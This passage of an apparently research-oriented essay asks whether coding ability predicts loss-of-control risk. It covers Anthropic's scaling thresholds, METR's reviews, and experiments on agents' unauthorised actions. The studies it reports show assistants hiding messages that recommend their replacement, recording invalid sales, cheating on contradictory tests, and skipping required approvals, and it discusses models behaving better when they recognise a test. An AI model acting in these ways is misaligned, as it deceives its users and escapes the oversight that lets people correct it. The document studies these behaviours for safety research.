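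Anthropic's 2024 policy called for closer testing once a model reached a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By METR's measure, the best models went from a one-hour horizon in early 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026, passing through the checkpoint's whole range in about a year. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 policy, objects that Anthropic had written nothing about scheming, control, or models copying themselves out of the company's systems, apart from a brief remark on replication. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into a lower one, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher one, the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development.

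These thresholds came with a commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Semafor reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the rewrite of the policy its most significant update yet.

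The current version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still Anthropic's latest in early December. A company using it can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

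- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

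Doubling the rate of AI progress is more demanding than it sounds, because yearly gains multiply. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year. Together, these gains are worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two such years of progress in one year would be worth 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, not 18. Doubling the rate of progress also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

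Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Coding ability is relevant to only some of these conditions. A company could reach the threshold by giving an existing model more access, without improving the model.

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must assess loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks and decide in advance what level of risk it would accept. The assessment must consider the model's capabilities, its tendencies, its access to tools and the amount of human oversight. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the relevant capabilities, but it sets no coding score above which a model counts as dangerous.

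### What a failed test can rule out

The early checkpoints all relied on the rule-out claim. If a model must be able to complete a four-hour programming task to undermine human control, a company can rule out that danger in any model that fails the task, without further argument. If the model passes, the company needs another reason to think it safe.

A coding test can rule out a danger only if the danger requires the skill being tested. The incidents with the web form and the German wiki took very little programming, so a coding test could not have ruled them out. The test works better for tasks like copying a large model to a new machine.

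The test also has to bring out everything the model can do. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability. A model that deliberately did badly would be a harder problem, because better techniques might not reveal its full ability.

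Finally, the test needs a safety margin, since models keep improving until the company tests again. Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations that would cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later admitted that it couldn't predict so far ahead with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. With horizons doubling every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, six months would multiply the horizon by

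2^(182/131) ≈ 2.6.

A company could therefore be fairly sure that no model would reach an eight-hour horizon before the next round of tests only if today's best model had a horizon of about three hours or less. The checkpoint has to be set below the level where the danger begins, because a model could pass that level between tests.

### When models pass everything

By early 2026, this way of clearing models had nearly stopped working. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but it found this increasingly hard to establish and had to use assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Models were passing nearly everything in most of its autonomy tests. According to METR, Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

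The survey had only 16 respondents, all of whom worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders could not repeat it. Still, people who use a model every day may know more about its weaknesses than any benchmark can show. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

METR's own tests had the same problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on a more open-ended task.

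For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Three weeks later, for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked instead whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research or would do so once staff used the new model. This is closer to what people want to know, but outsiders can give a model a programming task far more easily than they can measure a company's rate of progress. Anthropic could also edit both summaries before METR approved the final text.

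In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction because the best task-based tests were saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing that summer's cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents provided information about behaviour that coding scores could not have supplied.

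Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models being better at covert action or recognising tests more often than it believes. A company that could still show its models failing a programming test would need far less of this argument.

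### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments in 2025, when it received the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. In early 2026, it reviewed the original and revised versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment in October. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

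The November review of the section on automated research is the most useful for judging early warnings. METR concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe and that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come before catastrophe is likely. The threshold concerns how fast AI is improving, and a company can improve its models very fast while they still lack the stealth or the motive to escape control.

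Anthropic had stated publicly that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public one could have imagined a much smaller acceleration. METR thought the public description understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

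Nobody can measure this precisely enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's separate estimate for October ranged from 1.3 to three, so the true figure could easily be on either side. METR also measured progress against March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping a little, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a baseline without significant help from AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

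On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company reached this conclusion from its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not from anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. It had also changed an earlier version of the filing to admit that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards.

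Forecasts give an earlier warning than benchmark trends, which only reveal research that a company has already done, but forecasts are also harder to check. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Under the policy, Anthropic will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that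 catastrophic risk is contained. With several companies at similar stages of AI development, the condition about competitors may never be met.

Before the announcement, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic changed its definition between its February and August reports, but then declared the threshold met. That counts somewhat against the prediction, although the declaration had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had under a policy that required a pause.

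### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If good coding speeds up research, companies whose AI writes most of their code should be progressing faster. The evidence differs between companies. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its engineers' code output almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Even a real eightfold gain in coding speed would have a limited effect. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of the time a research project needs, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

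1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) ≈ 1.5.

Even if coding took no time at all, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. For the eightfold gain alone to double the speed of research, coding would have to account for 57% of the work. A doubling therefore suggests that AI is also helping with other parts of research, or that something else has changed, such as the amount of computing power.

OpenAI has published figures on those other parts. Its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but their performance was uneven. According to OpenAI's November report, agents working without help completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, even though programming might be expected to be the easy part. A researcher still has to find out which tasks the agent failed, and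 checking an almost correct result can take as long as doing the work. The median researcher nevertheless used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so OpenAI evidently finds the help valuable.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment. This is the clearest example of a company that has AI that codes very well but no measurable acceleration.

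A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. AI could contribute a lot to each model without speeding up progress if research was also getting harder. Things may also have changed during the autumn. But the October report included measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

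Unreleased models may explain some of the disagreement between companies. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, with the Mythos models, in an otherwise unchanged trend. When the internal models were included, the estimated acceleration rose to about 1.9. Others outside the company had underestimated it, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

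*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether AI can make up for the scarcity of good research judgement. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed experiments and drew conclusions. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the comparison. The study included 24 experts, and Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as their best attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

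This weakens the objection that computing power and judgement limit research more than code does, because choosing better experiments allows more progress with the same computing power. However, eight tasks can't cover everything researchers do, and an agent in such a test can learn from each experiment's result. METR and Epoch AI saw poor judgement in work where the agent had to decide what was worth measuring, so a model could be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still pursue the wrong question.

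### Forecasts from coding milestones

Some forecasters use the time-horizon trend to predict when AI will automate AI research. They choose a horizon that would be long enough, extend the trend to that point, and estimate how much faster research would go from there. The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the one before.

Suppose that agents start with a 40-hour horizon, the next doubling takes four months, and full automation requires ten doublings. That would be a horizon of about 41,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of one person's work. If each doubling takes d times as long as the previous one, the total time in months is

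4 × (1 − d^10) / (1 − d),

or simply 40 months if d is 1.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 7.2 months | 18 months |
| 10% shorter | 7.6 months | 26 months |
| The same | 8.0 months | 40 months |
| 10% longer | 8.4 months | 64 months |

After two doublings, the four cases are only about five weeks apart, far too close for METR's imprecise measurements to distinguish. After ten, they are almost four years apart. In a January 2026 note, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper described the same problem in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing one assumption about how the difficulty of doublings grows could move the model's forecast for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

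The number of doublings is also uncertain, because nobody knows what horizon full automation would require. Forecasters then have to convert horizons into research speed, which according to the METR note would require data on how long people spend prompting an agent, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves. Longer horizons don't reduce this effort proportionally. If an agent needs help five times instead of ten, but each problem takes 12 minutes to sort out instead of six, the person still spends an hour helping it.

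Mowshowitz also cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. This forecast doesn't require a conversion from task lengths, but it still assumes that a recent trend will continue. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

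### What faster research would mean for control

Faster research would leave people less time to find problems. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If progress doubled in speed, a six-month gap between reports would contain as much change as a year did before. Reviews also take time. METR's review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July came out nearly four months later, on 5 November, and Anthropic had released several newer models by then.

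It could also make a company's work harder for people to follow. Anthropic warned in its filing that as Claude does more of this work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", Zinner reports. This resembles the gradual loss of control that Carlucci and colleagues describe. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Anthropic wanted the world to keep the option of slowing down or pausing.

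Evidence about safety may also become less trustworthy. Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI research is automated, companies consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence in a risk assessment, because those systems may have done much of the analysis.

Faster research doesn't by itself imply any of this. Research could go twice as fast while people still chose every project and approved every important change, and DeepMind's 88% figure shows how much some companies still direct the work. Speed also doesn't make a model more inclined to act against people. AI could speed up work on alignment and monitoring too, perhaps enough to keep pace.

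Whether safety research will keep pace with model development depends partly on what AI is good at. Benchmarks can usually show whether a model has become more capable. There is no comparably clear test for whether a model has hidden aims, and agents have been much weaker at work without a clear measure of success. AI could therefore speed up the development of new models more than it speeds up safety research. A company could compensate by putting more people and computing power into safety research, or by slowing development until that research caught up.

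## What evidence would tell the competing views apart?

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one of the three views, so it does little to tell them apart. For example, models that code better also do better on replication tests, but people who hold the narrow-skill view would expect this too, because those tests consist largely of software work.

| Observation | General-skill view | Narrow-skill view | Joint-conditions view |
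|---|---|---|---|
| A model gets extra training on programming alone | Stealth and planning improve too | Only programming and closely related skills improve | Some other skills improve, but harm rises only if propensity and access allow it |
| Two models code equally well after different training | Similar rates of unauthorised action | Rates differ, with no link to coding | Rates differ in line with what the training rewarded |
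| The same model gets tighter permissions | Harm falls a little, because able agents find ways around | Harm falls, however well the model codes | Harm falls a lot |
| Researchers compare coding scores and harm across many models | Coding predicts harm well | Coding predicts harm poorly | Coding predicts harm only among models with similar propensity and access |

The joint-conditions view is the hardest to refute because its supporters can explain almost any result afterwards. They can attribute a strong coder's good behavior to low propensity and an incident caused by a weak coder to too much access. Researchers can test the view only if they measure propensity and permissions before they count the harm.

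### How much a result should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how far a result should change someone's mind. It multiplies the probability they gave each view beforehand by how likely the result would be if that view were true, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

In a hypothetical experiment, one model takes unauthorised actions ten times as often as another with the same coding score but different training.

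| View | Belief before | Chance of this result | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-skill | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Narrow-skill | 20% | 50% | 0.10 | 33% |
| Joint-conditions | 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

The general-skill view loses most of its support. The narrow-skill view remains two-thirds as likely as the joint-conditions view, because the result was equally likely under both.

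Another experiment could distinguish between those two. Suppose extra programming practice makes a model better at a stealth test it never trained on, and this result had a probability of 80%, 10% and 60% under the three views. The probabilities of the views then become 29%, 7% and 64%. This second update assumes that the two results are independent. If both experiments used the same models, the second result should count for less.

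### Comparing many models

Researchers could collect coding scores, general capability scores and rates of unauthorised action for many models, then test whether coding scores still predict unauthorised action among models of equal general capability. If they do, something about programming itself adds to the danger. If they don't, the result is consistent with the general-skill view, which holds that coding scores matter only as a sign of general ability. It would count against that view only if general capability also failed to predict unauthorised action.

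Coding and general capability rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If their correlation is 0.95, the uncertainty about coding's own effect grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.2.

Making up for this would take about ten times as many models, and the comparison by Huang and colleagues had only 13.

Researchers at AISI did something similar in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), testing 23 models in 11 simulated workplace settings, with more than 600,000 runs in total. In one setting, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide one that recommends getting rid of the assistant. The researchers independently varied 12 features of these settings. Six were strategic features, such as a threat of replacement or the presence of oversight, which should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. The other six included the date and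 the amount of irrelevant text.

Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four capability levels, mainly by METR's time horizon. If models became more calculating as their time horizons grew, strategic features should have explained more of the behaviour of the strongest group. They found no such trend. Strategic and non-strategic features had about equal influence overall, and it made little difference whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything.

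The more capable models did react more strongly when their goals conflicted with those of the people around them, though some of this may be innocent. In one setting, recent Claude models didn't send an email the user had asked for, often to ask for clarification first, and the study counted this as unsanctioned.

The study is weak evidence against the idea that models become better at scheming as they become better at coding. It can't show whether models that code better misbehave more often, because the researchers measured how each feature changed a model's behaviour and did not aim to compare overall rates. Those rates would also mean little, because the first versions of the settings typically produced no misbehaviour and the researchers rewrote them until some appeared.

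### Changing the training

A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model. The first would practise programming tasks with strict checks, the second would practise the same tasks with checks that are easy to cheat, and the third would get the same amount of training in something else, such as translation. The first two would train until they reach the same score on a coding test that neither can cheat on.

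All three copies then take tests of stealth, persuasion and planning, and get opportunities to act without permission. If the two copies trained to program behave differently, their coding ability can't be the reason. If both are better at stealth than the copy trained to translate, programming practice also improves stealth.

Nobody seems to have run quite this experiment, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, including mathematics and programming. It used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. Five involved no programming. For instance, a sales agent short of its quota could record an invalid sale, and an email assistant could hide a message recommending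 a better assistant.

The trained models exploited such openings 32% to 170% more often than their predecessors. Averaged across the models, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The 43% increase is hard to explain on the narrow-skill view, since most of the training was on checkable problems and the behaviour still spread beyond them. But the increase was much smaller outside coding than within it.

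The training covered more than code, so the increase in cheating can't be attributed to programming alone. Some of the untrained models also couldn't get far enough in the complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat, so part of the increase reflects capability rather than propensity. A follow-up could count only the runs in which both models in a pair reached the point where cheating was possible.

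Researchers could also train a model to be worse at coding and see which other skills decline. But crude methods damage a model generally, and a model that loses track of long documents will be worse at both coding and deception. For comparison, researchers could remove a different skill, such as knowledge of French, from a second copy of the model. If losing coding hurt deception much more than losing French did, coding and deception would probably rely on some of the same abilities.

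### More reasoning, same model

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before acting. Turning it up can make a model more capable without changing its training, so researchers can use it as an easy way to vary capability while leaving other factors alone.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents*, fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, routine office jobs such as coding invoices and sorting bug reports. The instructions required 100% completion, but honest work could reach only 80% to 90%. The agents also had access to a tool they were forbidden to use. Each job had three versions. In the first, the agent could see that the tool would raise completion to 100%. In the second, it could learn this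 only by looking up the rules for counting completed work. In the third, the tool had no effect.

No agent called the forbidden tool in any of the 840 runs, at either the lowest or the highest effort. Terra had 84 runs for each combination of job version and effort. With no violations in 84 runs, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 3.5%.

For Terra, this rules out a change of more than 4.3 percentage points between low and high effort in any version of the jobs. The main comparison was whether extra effort had a different effect when the tool's usefulness was hidden, and that difference also fell within the seven-point margin Xu and Wu had set in advance. But they based the margin on the number of runs, not on how much harm would matter. If agents broke the rule once in 1,000 runs, there would still be about a 43% chance of seeing no violations in 840 runs.

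Xu and Wu had also predicted that a model would use extra effort to look up the rules where doing so could reveal a useful shortcut. Terra did look them up more often at high effort, but the rise was larger where the shortcut did nothing (from 39% to 79%) than where it secretly worked (from 48% to 73%). The prediction failed, and because it was on record, nobody could later claim that the theory had implied this result all along. However, the low-effort runs of each job always came before the high-effort ones, so any change in the service over those three days could have affected the comparison.

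Results from other studies of effort are mixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more exploitation at high effort than at low effort in all six models they compared, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where the effect went the other way. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini, when asked to fix a bug that didn't exist, correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that could easily be chance. By contrast, Bouke reads OpenAI's chart for its Hugging Face incident as showing that participation in the message board rose from about zero at the three lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest.

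The last result may differ from Xu and Wu's because Xu and Wu gave agents an explicit rule and an approved way to set aside work they couldn't finish. The agents in OpenAI's test faced tasks that were probably impossible, but they rarely gave up. Extra reasoning may do harm mainly when an agent has no honest way to finish. Bouke suggests instead that Xu and Wu's test environment blocked the forbidden tool, so no violation could be recorded. This can't be right, because their agents never tried to call the tool.

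Before a developer releases a new model, supporters of each view could also publish the rate of unauthorised action they expect from the model as a whole, given its coding scores and what is known about its training. Suppose the general-skill forecast is 12%, the joint-conditions forecast is 3%, and an independent tester then finds 4%. One such result could be luck, but it would be hard to explain ten that way. The tester would have to keep the test private, since a developer could otherwise train the model to pass it.

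### Scaffolds, rules and access

Researchers could test how much unauthorised action depends on the model, and how much on its scaffold and permissions, by running each of six models in each of four scaffolds with both narrow and wide permissions, making 48 combinations. Coding scores differ little between good scaffolds, but how often agents overstep could differ much more. Developers often train models to work in their own scaffolds, so some pairings would have an unfair advantage. Researchers would also need to measure coding ability in every combination, in case a scaffold increased harm by making the agent more capable.

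Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied the surroundings but kept a single scaffold. Their test, FORGE-BENCH, puts five models in simulated jobs such as managing a mailbox or restoring a cloud service. Every task is legitimate, and an approved way to do it always exists. The researchers switched three factors on and off independently:

- Goal pressure is urgency, such as an approaching deadline.
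- Weakened constraints means that the scaffold replaces the agent's history with a summary that leaves out what the agent must not do.
- Unsafe opportunity means that a forbidden action is available and would work.

The study counts any unauthorised action that takes effect as "loss of control", a much lower bar than people being unable to regain control. The table shows how often such unauthorised actions took effect in 1,200 runs across six kinds of job.

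| | No unsafe opportunity | Unsafe opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Rules still visible | 0% | 9% |
| Rules left out of the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros are true almost by definition, because an agent can't carry out a forbidden action that isn't available. The informative comparison is between 9% and 55%. Goal pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and the opportunity was present.

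Ying and colleagues then tested agents on ten new kinds of job that combined high pressure, missing rules and an opportunity to act unsafely. Agents overstepped in 62% of runs, and the rate fell to 0% when the researchers restored the rules and changed nothing else. On four of these jobs, they also replaced the agent's history with a summary. Agents overstepped in 0% of runs when the summary kept the rules and in 87% when it left them out, so the problem was the missing rules rather than the shorter history. In one job, the summary included the goal of repairing a production system but left out the requirement to wait for a manager's approval, and every agent went ahead without approval.

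These results fit the joint-conditions view well, since the same models went from frequent violations to none without any change in their coding ability. But most of the violations seem to have happened because the agents no longer knew about the rules, and a model with no tendency to misbehave might do the same. The 9% is better evidence about propensity, because those agents could see the rules and broke them anyway. The models also differed widely, from 30% to 92% in the ten new jobs, but five models are too few to tell whether coding ability contributed to the difference.

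### Counting incidents fairly

The most direct evidence would come from real use. A company could assign incoming tasks at random to a stronger or a weaker coding model, give both the same permissions and monitoring, and count unauthorised actions per hour. Random assignment would stop the stronger model from getting all the hard tasks. The company would also have to count total actions, since a fast agent does more in an hour, and inspect some logs by hand in case the stronger model was better at hiding what it did.

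Comparing the two models' incident rates would take a lot of use. If the weaker model causes one incident per 10,000 hours of use and the stronger model causes two, the company would need roughly 230,000 hours from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Existing records can't replace such a study. Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations and found that nine of the reports don't make clear whether the agent could have done its task within the rules. Only 23 of the evaluations distinguish an attempt that the environment blocked from one that took effect.

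Two studies that Bouke cites show why the distinction between attempts and successes matters. In one, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, they attempted them in 92% of runs (23 of 25) but succeeded in only 12% (three runs). The first group looks more than three times as bad by success rate but slightly better by attempt rate.

Equal permissions should include an equal option to give up on a task. Bouke also cites an experiment with programming tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of them, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person to look at. Two companies could therefore get very different incident rates from the same model if only one lets it ask for help.

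### How good is the evidence so far?

Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. The properties are agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only matched the intended one during training), persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Three raters judged each study on three kinds of validity:

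- Construct validity is whether the test measures the property at all. A model that seems to recognise a test may only remember seeing its questions during training.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the important parts of the property.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

The raters scored each kind as reasonable, as needing caution or as insufficient. A study's evidence was rated speculative if any score was "insufficient". With two or more "reasonable" scores, the property was rated highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the study's finding. With most other combinations, it was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

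Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, autonomous replication speculative, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) weakly implausible. They rated the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". This rating is a grade of the evidence, not a probability, so a property could be almost certain to exist and still be rated weakly plausible if every study of it had serious flaws. They did not calculate how the eight properties would combine, because nobody has a tested model of that.

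The research on coding provided no better evidence than the other research. METR's original time-horizon paper was weak evidence of agency, and its comparison across fields was speculative.

No study got a "reasonable" score for external validity. That score required several families of models, realistic conditions, varied prompts and some check on whether the models recognised the test. Many of the studies used staged crises or told the model to pursue a goal no matter what, and some tested mainly one developer's models.

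Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to reach a high score for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of replication would let a model steal its own weights, pay for servers and resist shutdown. If the model succeeded, the researchers would have caused the accident they were studying. A lack of realistic evidence for the worst cases is therefore not very reassuring.

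This limit doesn't fully explain the verdict. A study needed only two "reasonable" scores to earn a strong grade, so it didn't have to be realistic. Only one study earned a strong grade, and it counted against situational awareness. The grades also depend on how strict the raters are. The paper estimates that lenient raters might have called agency and strategic deception highly plausible, while strict ones might have called most of the properties speculative.

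The review covers studies found up to August 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Those incidents are more realistic than the experiments because agents broke into real systems, but there were no control groups. Neither kind of evidence makes up for the other's weakness. Random assignment in real use would be very valuable because it would combine realism with a control group.

### Recognised tests and related models

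Two problems affect most of these designs. The first is that models may recognise that they are being tested. Xu and Wu found no sign of this in their runs, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models rarely mentioned it. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, the most recent Claude models most often mentioned that they might be in a test.

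An invented example shows how much this could flatter better coders. Suppose two models each overstep in 20% of the situations they take to be real and 2% of those they take to be tests. The weaker model recognises 10% of tests, and the stronger one recognises 80%. Their measured rates are

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

In tests, the stronger model looks three times as well behaved as the weaker one, although the two would behave identically in real use. Making tests more realistic should help, but it is hard to know which details reveal that a scenario is a test. When Järviniemi and colleagues varied their settings, even an explicit conflict between the model's goals and people's no more than about doubled the odds that a Claude model would mention being tested.

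The second problem is that few model families are independent. The 23 models in that study came from four developers, and models from one developer share data, methods and safety training. If half of the variation in behaviour lies between developers, 23 models carry about as much information as seven unrelated ones:

23 / (1 + (23/4 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 7.

With seven models, a correlation between coding ability and misbehaviour would have to exceed about 0.75 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Even models from different developers aren't fully independent. One of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested was trained on the outputs of two other developers' models.

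Experiments that train copies of a single model avoid the second problem, because the copies differ only in the training under study. They need far fewer models to show that a kind of training causes misbehaviour, but researchers have to repeat them on other model families before they can generalise much about AI systems.
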